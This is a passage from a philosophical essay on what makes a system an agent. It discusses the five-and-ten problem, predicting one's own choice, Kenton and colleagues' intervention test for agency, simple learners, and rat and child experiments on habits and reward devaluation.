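α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

These are the same only if α or β is zero. So a machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ can't copy any superposition of them. This is the *no-cloning theorem*, and it implies that no machine can perfectly copy a quantum state without knowing something about it in advance.

Adlam and colleagues call a system "purely quantum" if it involves no measurements and lacks the constant contact with surroundings that gives everyday objects definite properties. Such an agent would struggle from the start to build a world model, because it couldn't copy the unknown states around it. It could move a state from its environment into storage, but then it could no longer act on that state in the environment. It also couldn't copy the stored state to try out a second action. If it undid the first test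 to start again, it would erase the result.

Suppose the agent's surroundings happen to contain many qubits in the same unknown state. The agent can then test each action on a different qubit, but it still can't reliably carry out the better one. In one of their examples, the agent wants a qubit to be in the state |0⟩, and it can either leave the qubit alone or flip it. Each qubit has a 75% chance of being found in |0⟩, so leaving it alone is better. The agent tests leaving alone on one qubit and flipping on another, and a mechanism applies whichever works to a third. Since neither test has a definite result, the mechanism applies a mixture of the two actions. The third qubit then has a 62.5% chance of being found in |0⟩, so the agent would have done better to leave it alone without deliberating.

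Imperfect copies don't help much. The best method for making *M* equally good copies of an unknown qubit gives each copy a fidelity (the chance that it would pass a test for being the original) of (2*M* + 1)/(3*M*). This is 5/6 for two copies and 7/9 for three, and it falls towards 2/3 as *M* grows. A qubit in a random state would have a fidelity of 1/2 on average. So the agent's information about each option gets worse as it considers more options.

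None of this rules out ordinary agents, since people and computers store information in states that they can copy. But it is a problem for theories that say a person's deliberation happens in an undisturbed quantum state in the brain.

The argument depends heavily on its concept of agency, because it shows something about what comparison requires and bears on agency only if agents have to compare. Copying isn't itself a mark of agency, since photocopiers do it. Adlam and colleagues explicitly exclude a system that could reset any qubit to |0⟩, because it would never need to deliberate. They also say that a purely quantum system can carry out a single calculation that leads from an input to an action. So if Frankfurt is right that a spider can guide its legs without comparing anything, the argument doesn't rule out purely quantum agents that act as the spider does.

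### The five-and-ten problem

Adlam and colleagues say that a world model includes the agent's own place in the world. This creates a difficulty that has nothing to do with quantum mechanics. If the model is good enough, it will include the fact that the agent is going to take the bus, and it is then unclear what the agent should predict about walking.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game from outside it, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and her choice of action is another fact about that world. Only one action will ever happen, so it isn't obvious what it means for her to choose a better action than the rest.

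Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and money is all she cares about. One standard way to evaluate an option is to ask how likely each result is, given that she takes the option. The probability of a result *B* given an option *A* is P(*A* and *B*) divided by P(*A*). If she already knows she won't take the $5, both probabilities are zero for that option, so the probability of any result of taking it is 0/0, which is undefined.

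Logic leads to a stranger result. A program can be given its own code and the code of a simple world that gives it whatever it takes. The program searches at length for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", with *x* greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect the search to fail, because the 10 is obviously worth more.

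Now let *P* be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of *P*. Given enough time, the program will find it.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the program will take the 5.
3. The first half of *P* is then true, because the program takes the 5 and gets 5. The second half is true as well, because the program doesn't take the 10.
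4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The program can prove this much by studying its own code.
5. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if a system can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then it can prove *P*. In symbols, □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*, where □ means "it is provable that".
6. The program therefore finds a proof of *P* and takes the 5.

Nothing in the proof is false. The program does get $5, and "if it takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense, simply because the program doesn't take the 10. The mistake is to use such a statement as a forecast. When the commuter thinks "if I walk, I'll get wet", she means that walking would get her wet, and deciding not to walk wouldn't be enough to make that true. More thinking won't help the program, because its own choice makes the statement true.

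One of several possible repairs is to have the program look for short proofs first and act on the first pair of values it finds. It would then take the $10 in this simple world, but in a world that is harder to analyse, the misleading proof may be shorter.

Perhaps an agent should never be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This avoids the undefined 0/0, but the forecasts may still be absurd. Suppose a robot would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It predicts that if it went right, it would also be malfunctioning in other ways and would probably come to harm. So it always goes left, however good the right-hand path is.

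An agent could instead occasionally try actions at random and learn from what happens. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this shows only what happens when an agent does something *unpredictably*. A security guard might get away with one random theft that nobody could have foreseen. But if stealing were the guard's normal policy, an interviewer who was a good judge of character (or could read the guard's code) would not have offered the guard the job.

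*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a more defiant strategy, in which the agent acts against any proof of what it will do. If it finds a proof that it will take the $5, it takes the $10. This means there can be no correct proof of its choice for it to find, so it can't rule out an option in advance and draw silly conclusions from that option being impossible.

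Demski and Garrabrant think the problem shows that nobody has fully explained what an agent does when it works out the consequences of an act it won't perform. They don't claim that future machines will turn down the $10, which people have no trouble taking. For the deliberative account, the missing explanation means that "predicts what each option would bring about" is harder to define than it looks, at least for agents that can predict themselves.

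### Whether you can predict your own choice

Perhaps a deliberator shouldn't predict what she will choose. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a weak and a strong version of this idea. In the weak version, she must regard each of her options as a serious possibility while she deliberates, so nothing she is certain of can rule it out. In the strong version, she shouldn't even assign probabilities to her options.

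He argues for the strong version with a bet. Suppose the commuter prefers the bus to walking, and someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she takes the bus. Even if the bet costs £9.99, she can buy it, take the bus, and make a penny. So she should be willing to pay anything up to £10. If her probability for something is the rate at which she would bet on it, then her probability of taking the bus is 1, and she is certain that she will take it. By the weak thesis, walking is no longer one of her options. The same goes for any option that she likes less than another. Principles of rational choice would then have no use, because they could never rule out an option that was still available.

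Levi thinks it would be useless for her to assign a probability to taking the bus, because she couldn't use it in the normal way to work out what her options are worth. He doesn't think it would be contradictory.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), replies that betting rates aren't always a good guide to probabilities. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if someone promised him a million dollars for doing so, because the prize could keep him awake. A bet on your own choice interferes with the choice in a similar way.

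Hájek also questions whether being certain that you will choose rationally means being certain *what* you will choose. You may need to deliberate to find out which option is rational. Even if you are certain that you will order the red wine, you are still able to order the white.

The strong thesis also has odd consequences. Suppose Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and he knows that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife's being worried either. That seems a lot to accept on the basis of an argument about bets. The weak thesis is more plausible, but only when read as a claim about what the deliberator has already ruled out, not about what she is able to do.

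The philosopher James Joyce, by contrast, thinks you can assign a probability to an act while you are deciding whether to do it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote him as agreeing with Levi that "I'm likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks you can avoid it just by leaving the act's probability out of the calculation of what the act is worth. On his account, as the commuter thinks about the bus, her confidence that she will decide to take it rises and falls with how good it looks, and she has decided when she becomes certain. Her confidence isn't wishful thinking, because a belief of this kind makes itself true.

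Joyce infers that a person who is deliberating may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, such as her record of taking the bus on bad mornings. He calls this the *evidential autonomy thesis*. It applies only to the choice she is making now. If she is deciding whether to buy a yearly bus pass, she should still consider evidence about how often she will use it.

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce describes the commuter's growing inclination towards the bus as a belief about what she will do, whereas Levi's tradition calls it an intention. Both sides accept that she doesn't discover what she will do the way she discovers whether it is raining. That is enough to explain why the program in the five-and-ten problem seems to reason backwards when it treats its own choice as something to prove and then uses the proof to decide.

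### Treating an act as an intervention

If an agent may ignore the evidence about what it will do, it can work out the consequences of an act as if someone had set the act from outside. In Judea Pearl's framework, the agent starts with a model of what causes what, deletes whatever normally determines the act, sets the act to the option it is considering, and sees what follows in the rest of the model.

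When the commuter treats taking the bus as an intervention, she deletes the link from oversleeping to taking the bus, so she can't infer whether she overslept from imagining herself on the bus. This is why the bus ranked as the safer choice despite her record of being late when she takes it.

The approach also gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. Running the world's program with the act set to "take the 10" yields $10, and running it with the act set to "take the 5" yields $5. Neither result depends on what the agent's own program would have done, so there is no division by zero and no misleading proof.

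Causal decision theory uses a closely related formula. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act *A* as

*U*(*A*) = Σ<sub>K</sub> P(*K*) *u*(*A*, *K*),

where each *K* is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The probability of *K* is the same for every act. The predictive controller's calculation about the window had this form, because the chance of an open window was 10% whichever setting it considered.

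An agent who reasons like this doesn't have to believe anything false, although Price has written that agents always consider their own possible actions to be uncaused by external factors. The commuter's choice surely has causes, but she can leave them out of her calculation without denying that they exist. The predictive controller's model takes the heating power as an input, and the controller enters "off", "half" and "full" in turn. The model doesn't represent the program that will determine the real setting, but all three forecasts can be accurate even if the controller was always going to pick half power. In the same way, the commuter can work out what would happen if she walked, whether or not determinism leaves her any chance of walking.

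So the controller already treats its acts as interventions. If it isn't an agent, it must lack something else. A plain thermostat doesn't treat its acts this way, because it has no model that includes its own output.

Someone still has to decide where that place is. Demski and Garrabrant remark that dividing the world into an agent and a world "with a hole for the agent" is most of the task. An engineer made this division for the controller. The division is harder to make when the world contains something that behaves like the agent. Suppose two identical controllers heat two identical rooms on one circuit, and the fuse blows if both run at full power. Energy is cheap, so each would prefer full power. The first controller sets its own heating to full in its model, leaves the other at its current half power, and forecasts a comfortable 20.5 °C. The second makes the same forecast, so both switch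 to full power and the fuse blows.

Neither heater affects the other, so a causal model gives the first controller no reason to change both settings at once. But the two controllers run the same program on the same readings, so both will pick the same setting. Demski and Garrabrant consider treating an agent as having full control over its exact copies and less control over things that only resemble it, but they leave open how this would work. Until someone settles that, even a complete description of the controllers, rooms and wiring doesn't determine what choosing "full power" would do.

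## Changing behaviour when its consequences change

An experimenter can test whether a system's behaviour depends on its consequences without knowing what, if anything, the system forecasts. In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues build on this idea, proposing that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it, whereas a rock that happens to fit a pipe wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

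This turns the dependence claim from the first section into a test. The deliberative account also involves counterfactuals, in the broad sense, but it puts them in the agent's reasoning, as when the commuter thinks, "If I walk, I'll get wet." The test uses a counterfactual about the commuter herself, "If walking kept her dry, she would walk." An experimenter could discover this, perhaps by putting a roof over the path, even if she had never thought about it. A commuter who drifted into walking without ever thinking it over would therefore pass the test.

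Changing the situation also helps with a problem in the goal-directedness score described earlier. MacDermott and colleagues grant that their score measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the circumstances already observed. If the cheese is always in a yellow dish, a mouse that runs to it may want the cheese or the dish, and both goals get the same score. If someone moves the cheese out of the dish, only one of the goals will still predict where the mouse runs.

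### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It sets off left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse values getting the cheese at 1 and missing it at 0.

If the mouse goes right, it can find the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The probability of finding it is

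(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70.

If the mouse goes left, its probability of getting the cheese is (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30, so it should go right. The experimenter can then change where the cheese usually is, or how often the mouse slips.

| Cheese on the right | Mouse slips | Going right finds it | Going left finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 70% | 30% |
| 10% | 25% | 30% | 70% |
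| 90% | 75% | 30% | 70% |
| 10% | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 25% | 55% | 45% |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the changes will go left in the second and third cases and right in the others. In the last row, the cheese is on the right 60% of the time instead of 90%. Going right is still better, so a mouse that keeps doing so hasn't failed the test. To test the mouse, the experimenter has to make a change large enough to alter which action is best.

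The mouse also has to find out about the change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts the definition, states this condition explicitly: the systems would adapt "if they were aware" that their decisions had different effects. An experimenter can tell a person about the change, but a mouse can learn of it from repeated trials, so she should move the cheese permanently and give the mouse time to notice. If she moves it once without the mouse noticing, the mouse will go right as usual, and this doesn't count against its being an agent.

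### Finding the decision and the goal

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure that starts from a list of variables, none marked in advance as anyone's decision or goal. Here the variables are the direction the mouse sets off in, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a *mechanism*, which fixes how it depends on earlier variables. The mechanism for the direction is the mouse's rule for choosing. The mechanism for the final square is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side.

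Putting the mouse on the left-hand square changes a variable but no mechanism, whereas sprinkling sand on the ice changes a mechanism. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed as far as she can, and sees whether another responds. She finds that the mouse's rule responds both to the ice and to where the cheese usually is, but the ice doesn't respond to the cheese.

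Such a response isn't enough to identify a goal, because the mouse doesn't care about the ice for its own sake. To show this, the experimenter gives the mouse cheese on half the days, wherever it ends up, so that its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The mouse then has no reason to change its rule when she makes the ice more slippery, so she discards the link between the ice and the rule. She keeps the link from the cheese to the rule, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to remove.

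She then checks whether the mouse adapts *because of* the consequences of its choice. Whichever way it sets off, she carries it to a square she picks by tossing a coin. The mouse now gets the cheese half the time in either direction, so moving the cheese should no longer affect the rule. If the rule does stop responding to the move, she keeps the link, and the procedure labels the direction a decision and getting the cheese the goal.

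A river shows why it is useful to require that the response *disappear*. Suppose a river can flow down either of two channels, and it scours soft rock faster than hard rock. If the soft rock were on the left instead of the right, the left channel would eventually become deeper and take most of the water. So the river changes course when its flow affects the ground differently, which sounds like an agent adapting its policy. But if engineers line both channels with concrete, so that the flow no longer affects their depth, and set the depths themselves, the water still goes down the deeper channel. The river doesn't meet the requirement, because it was responding to depth all along and not to what its own flow would do.

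The procedure can also distinguish a system's aims from its side effects. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a program that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had argued in an earlier paper with different colleagues that such a program has no incentive to change people's opinions, because it aims at predicted clicks rather than real ones. But engineers usually build the user model from past clicks. If people started reacting differently to what they saw, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. By this test, the program's influence on opinions is goal-directed, even though no one gave it the goal of changing opinions.

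### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies all the agents, decisions and goals, given five assumptions. Agents must choose what is best for them in every situation, which requires them to know about the experimenter's changes. An agent must always break ties between equally good options in the same way, so that it doesn't switch for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on earlier ones in any way she likes. Each agent's decisions must affect something it values, and separate agents must have separate goals. Only decisions may respond to other mechanisms in the way the procedure looks for.

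The procedure counts a person and a robot that share a goal as a single agent. It may also miss an agent whose choice affects its own reward only by changing another agent's policy. These results are awkward for someone counting agents, but they don't cast much doubt on the idea behind the definition.

The assumption that only decisions respond in the right way is more important, because it rules out false positives. Without it, the procedure can still detect real decisions under weaker conditions, but it may also pick out things that aren't decisions. The proof starts with a system whose agents are already specified and shows that the experiments recover them. This is a useful check on someone modelling a system of agents, but it can't show that everything that passes the test is an agent, since the proof nearly assumes this.

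Leaving out a variable can also produce a strange answer. Kenton and colleagues consider a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory that makes it, and the correctness of its readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, she finds that a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer, and the procedure labels the thermometer a decision. They reply that this isn't unreasonable, because someone did decide to produce a thermometer of that kind. But that was the designer, and a reader who saw only the smaller model might think the thermometer had made the decision.

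### The reversed heater

When somebody opened a window, the heating ran for more of the time, but the thermostat's rule stayed the same. The thermostat seemed to adapt only because the open window changed how often the room reached the thermostat's switching temperatures.

*Discovering Agents* proposes a harder test, in which the heater starts to cool the room. With the earlier figures, the heater now removes 4.5 °C an hour and the cold street another 1.5 °C. When the room reaches 19.5 °C, the thermostat switches the heater on, and the temperature falls at 6 °C an hour at first. A person at the switch would soon turn the heater off, but the thermostat never will, because its rule keeps the heater on while the room is cold. By this definition, then, the thermostat isn't an agent.

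The predictive controller from the previous section also fails this test if its model is fixed. It keeps predicting that half power will bring the room to 19 °C, so it keeps choosing half power while the room freezes. It still represents three options, predicts their outcomes and selects the best, so comparing options is not sufficient for passing the test. A controller that re-estimated the heater's effect from its temperature readings would pass, because it would learn that heating made the room colder and would choose "off".

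A defender of the fixed controller could say that it isn't aware of the change, and that an unaware person would fail too. If an engineer typed the heater's new effect into the controller's model, it would choose "off". But the engineer could also swap two wires in the plain thermostat so that it turned the heater on when the room was too warm, and it would then regulate the temperature on a hot day. The reason to count the first change as informing the controller and the second as rebuilding the thermostat seems to be that only the controller has a part that represents the effect of heating, which the engineer can correct while leaving the rest alone. We therefore sometimes have to look inside a system to know whether we have tested it fairly.

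### A network with fixed weights

The same difficulty arises for artificial neural networks. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts a network's weights (the numbers inside it) so that rewarded actions become more likely. Engineers often freeze the weights after training. Suppose they train a network in the mouse's place and freeze it once it reliably goes right. If they then move the cheese to the left, the network still goes right and finds the cheese 30% of the time instead of 70%. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained network of this kind generally isn't an agent, but that the training process is, because training in the new conditions would produce a network that goes left.

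Orseau and colleagues, who judge agency by which description best explains behaviour, lean towards the opposite view. One of their examples is a network from the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network can play at a high level by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. Describing it as a mechanism would mean listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

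In a version of Go where the player with *less* territory wins, the frozen network would keep taking territory and lose, while a human player would change her approach as soon as she heard the new rule. The goal description was accurate only as long as taking more territory meant winning. This is a good reason to prefer the intervention test if we want to know what goal the network itself has. The goal description is still very useful for predicting the network's moves in ordinary Go.

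However, a language model can change its behaviour even when its weights are frozen. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note that language models can learn some things from a prompt. If you tell such a model that the red button now does what the green one used to do, it may switch buttons.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any policy counts as adaptive or fixed depending on which changes in behaviour we decide to count. The rule that takes the model from everything in its prompt to its next word has stayed the same, but the rule "press red when the room is cold" has changed. A person may also follow one complicated, unchanging rule, which in the commuter's case would link everything that has ever happened to her with what she does next. She still passes the test if we take her policy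 to be how she gets to work. An experimenter therefore has to define "policy" before starting, and should use the same standard for people and machines.

It isn't obvious that every training process is an agent either. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, discusses AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives an image, assigns a probability to each category, and then receives the correct label, which a program uses to adjust its weights. Butlin denies that AlexNet is an agent because its outputs don't affect which images it receives next, so it can't produce an output as a means to something later. But its training seems to pass Kenton and colleagues' test if we include its score among the variables. If we change which answers earn a good score, it learns to give different answers, and if we make the score independent of its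 answers, it has nothing to adapt to. Anyone who agrees with Butlin about AlexNet should regard this as a false positive.

### Whether to count the creation process

Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat much like the trained network. Had its designers known that the heater would cool the room, they would have wired it differently. So although the thermostat is not an agent on its own, the thermostat together with its creation process is. They grant that it may seem inconvenient to have to consider how a system was created, but they think it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

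This view has some merit, because it explains why the thermostat suits its heater so well, which would otherwise look like a coincidence. It also fits an idea that Butlin describes as one of the most powerful in modern philosophy of mind, that a thing's origins can set standards for what it does. A thermostat that heats a sweltering room is going wrong because someone made it to do something else, whereas a glacier can't go wrong because it isn't supposed to do anything.

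But something can have a function without being an agent. Butlin's example is the heart, which can perform its function well or badly. A thermostat and its designer pass the test together because the designer passes it alone. By the same reasoning, an umbrella together with its creation process would be an agent, since people would make umbrellas differently if rain fell upwards. This shows only that somebody made the umbrella for a reason, which we already knew, and not whether the umbrella itself does anything.

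Including the creation process also changes the question from whether a system *would change* what it does if its effects changed to whether it *would have been different* if its effects had been different from the start. If the heater's designer died years ago, nothing will adapt when the heater goes wrong this winter, though it is still true that she would have built a different device if its effects had been different.

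The case for including the training process is stronger with reinforcement learning. If the cheese moves, engineers who don't know it has moved can still get a network that goes left by running the same training program again. The program itself does the adapting, whereas with the thermostat the designer does all of it.

This contrast helps with an older dispute about whether agency requires learning. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system acts only if learning has connected its internal states to its behaviour. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good is acting, whereas a thermostat, whose connections come from a factory, is not. Dennett asked why learning should matter and not design or evolution. Butlin finds it unsatisfying just to reply that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents, and suggests that agents may need some independence from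 what their designers knew. The reversed heater shows that a system that is still learning has this independence, because it can respond to changes that happen after it was made, even ones nobody foresaw.

Including the creation process helps explain why simple devices fit their purposes. It is not just a way to save the definition, because Kenton and colleagues accept that the thermostat itself doesn't meet it. It would be just that if we chose a system's boundary only after seeing which boundary gave the answer we wanted. If someone asks whether the thermostat is an agent, the answer should be about the thermostat alone, and it is not an agent.

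### Letting the future influence the past

In *Saving Time* (2021), published by the AI safety research institute MIRI, Scott Garrabrant suggests that "agency is time travel". He means that an agent lets the future affect the past by modelling the consequences of its actions and acting on that basis. A commuter, for example, takes the bus at eight because she expects to arrive at nine.

An action's consequences can't literally influence the action. Someone who hasn't heard that a strike has stopped the buses will still walk to the bus stop, and her late arrival has no influence on that earlier choice. Garrabrant's solution is to separate the consequences from an abstract model of them. The model causes the choice, which causes the actual consequences. The influence seems to run backward in time because we use one name for both the model and the consequences.

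Kenton and colleagues observe that their account has the same structure. In the mouse's world, the direction the mouse chooses affects which square it ends up on, and that affects whether it gets the cheese. Between the mechanisms, the influence runs the other way, from where the cheese usually is to the mouse's rule for choosing a direction.

They also show how such a backward link can arise without any model of the future. Suppose a program chooses between two levers every day and sometimes gets a reward. Its rule for choosing on Tuesday depends on which lever it pulled on Monday and whether it got a reward. Every cause comes before its effect. But if we leave out Monday's events and treat the two days as one, we get a link from how the levers give rewards to how the program chooses between them. The influence then seems to run from a choice's consequence back to that choice, when it really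 runs from Monday's consequence to Tuesday's choice.

This partly answers a complaint by MacDermott and colleagues that *Discovering Agents* never defines a mechanism. They point out that we can describe the same mouse with or without mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only in the description that has them. When a situation repeats, though, we have a natural way to tell mechanisms from variables, since a mechanism stays the same from one day to the next while the variables change. But many human choices don't repeat. A person may decide only once whether to emigrate, so we have to rely on what she would do if we told her something new about the country.

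### Adapting by trial and error

The program with the levers suggests that a system can adapt to the consequences of its behaviour without forecasting them. A clearer example is a very simple learner in the mouse's place, which stores a single number *r*, its probability of going right. Whenever it finds the cheese, it moves the probability of the turn it just made a tenth of the way towards 1. When it doesn't, it changes nothing.

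If going right finds the cheese with probability *P*<sub>R</sub> and going left with probability *P*<sub>L</sub>, the average change in *r* on each trial is

0.1 × *r*(1 − *r*)(*P*<sub>R</sub> − *P*<sub>L</sub>).

Suppose that *r* starts at 0.5. With the original figures of 0.70 and 0.30, it rises by 0.01 a trial on average, so the learner gradually comes to favour the right. When the experimenter moves the cheese, the two figures swap and *r* begins to fall. If it had reached 0.9, it would take something like 55 trials to get back to 0.5. (The learner must still go left now and then, or it would never discover that going left had become better.)

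The learner also passes the test of whether it adapts because of its effects. If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide where the learner ends up, *P*<sub>R</sub> and *P*<sub>L</sub> are equal and the formula gives zero wherever she puts the cheese, so *r* has no tendency to rise or fall. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the learner is an agent whose goal is the cheese, at least given enough trials.

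But the learner doesn't weigh alternatives. No part of it represents the ice or the cheese, or stores a value for the outcome of going left. The comparison between the two directions appears only in our formula, as *P*<sub>R</sub> − *P*<sub>L</sub>, while the learner has just the one number.

Other trial-and-error learners come closer to comparing. One common method, Q-learning, stores a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s* and mostly picks the action with the highest score. As Butlin explains, after each action it moves the score in the direction of

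*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward it has just received, γ is a discount for rewards that come later, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the best score available in the situation it has reached. Suppose that one door gives a reward of 1 immediately, and another leads to a room with a lever that pays 10. All scores start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each score moves half the way. The first pull raises the lever's score to 5. The next time the program goes through the second door, that door's score rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. The other door's score can never exceed 1 if the program's turn ends there, so the program now prefers the door that pays nothing at first.

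A defender of the deliberative account could say that these scores are predictions and that the program compares them. That is fair, but a score of 2.25 only sums up how well opening the door has gone so far. It doesn't represent a room, a lever or anything else that opening the door would bring about. The defender also can't say this about the learner with one number, which passes too.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* combines the adaptation definition with a requirement that an agent have an "outcome model", meaning that it can represent how actions relate to outcomes. The simple learner shows that these are separate requirements, at least for a task as small as finding cheese in one of two squares. (There are proofs that a system able to adapt well to a wide enough range of changes must contain a model of some kind.)

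Forecasting does make adaptation faster. MacDermott and colleagues describe adaptation as a matter of degree that takes place on different timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. A mouse with a model of the ice could change direction on the first trial after learning where the cheese had gone, whereas the simple learner needs dozens of trials and has to find some cheese on the left before it changes at all. Psychologists have tested animals for this difference by making a food less attractive and seeing whether an animal stops working for it before it has had a chance to learn from the new result.

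## Animals, young children and habits

Rats, apes and toddlers are natural candidates for agents that don't compare their options, because most people would say that they act and nobody expects them to calculate expected utilities. Adults acting out of habit are also candidates, since they often seem not to consider alternatives. But it is hard to tell whether a creature has compared its options, especially if it can't talk.

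### Pressing a lever for spoiled food

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects the food, or simply because the food has strengthened a tendency to press whenever it sees the lever. Watching the rat press isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two possibilities by making the food unpleasant. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that didn't depend on pressing. In one experiment the two foods came on different days, and in another they alternated within each session. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the others an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually do this by letting a rat eat the food and then giving the rat an injection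 that makes it sick. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

The lever produced nothing in the test, so the rats couldn't learn from pressing it that it now led to bad food. General wariness after being ill doesn't explain the result either, since both groups had acquired aversions, which later tests confirmed were about equally strong. The rats seem to have combined two things they learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad. The Q-learning program described earlier couldn't have done this, because its score for pressing would have stayed high until it pressed and got a worse result.

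There is good evidence that a rat can act on a forecast, but this experiment doesn't show that it compares options. The rat might predict only what pressing would bring, and press if it wanted that. Experiments with two actions give better evidence of comparison. In the 1980s, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to perform two actions for two different foods. After one food became unpleasant, the rats favoured the action that had produced the other. Even if each forecast only strengthens or weakens its own action and the stronger tendency wins, the rats are still selecting among options by their predicted outcomes, which is all the deliberative account requires.

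Psychologists have run a similar test on children aged two to four, using cartoons instead of food. The children learned to touch one picture on a screen to see clips from one series and another to see clips from a second. The experimenters then showed them one series over and over until the novelty wore off. When the pictures came back but no longer produced clips, the children mostly touched the picture that had produced the other series.

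### How practice makes a habit

In 1982, Christopher Adams repeated the lever experiment with different amounts of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food became unpleasant, but after 500 rewarded presses, rats pressed just as much as if the food had not changed. Psychologists call the second kind of pressing a *habit*. The rat keeps pressing even though it would refuse the food if offered it.

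The oldest explanation comes from Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which says that each reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response. After enough rewards, seeing the lever makes the rat press without any thought of food. This explains how a habit could form, but not why the rat stops acting on its forecast of food. Anthony Dickinson suggested that the rat acts on the forecast only while it experiences a connection between how fast it presses and how much food it gets. Early in training the rat's speed varies, and pressing faster brings more food. Later it presses and gets food at steady rates, so it no longer experiences that connection.

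In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) proposes that rats stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. His laboratory trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less when the food became unpleasant, so pressing had not become a habit. About 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit in rats that are free to press throughout a session. The rats trained with the tone had earned food in only about half the tones. When the experimenters changed the schedule so that every tone brought food, the rats formed a habit, despite having the same number of rewarded presses as a group that still earned food in only half the tones. The explanation is incomplete, because when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed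 habits on either schedule.

Choice also seems to prevent habits. Rats that choose between two actions with different rewards often stay sensitive to the value of each reward, even after long training. An experiment on 42 three-year-olds in Cambridge, England, had a similar result. The children touched pictures to earn clips from two cartoon series. Half of them saw both pictures on every trial and chose between them, and the other half saw one picture at a time. Both groups earned about ten clips from each series. After one series had lost its novelty, the children who had been choosing preferred the picture for the other series, but the others touched both pictures about equally. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, so the result needs support from other studies. It fits the idea that animals and children keep tracking what their actions will bring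 only when they have a choice to make.

The effect of long training on people is less clear. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that after long training people kept responding for a reward that had lost its value, as Adams had found with rats. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) describes five experiments in which longer training did not strengthen people's habits. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used a different test, in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People who had practised for three days reduced their pressing just as much as people who had practised less.

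Some apparent habits may also not be habits. Experimenters often devalue a snack by letting people eat a lot of it, but someone who still wants a little more has a good reason to keep pressing the button for it. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) suggests that weak devaluation produced many of the apparent habits in earlier experiments.

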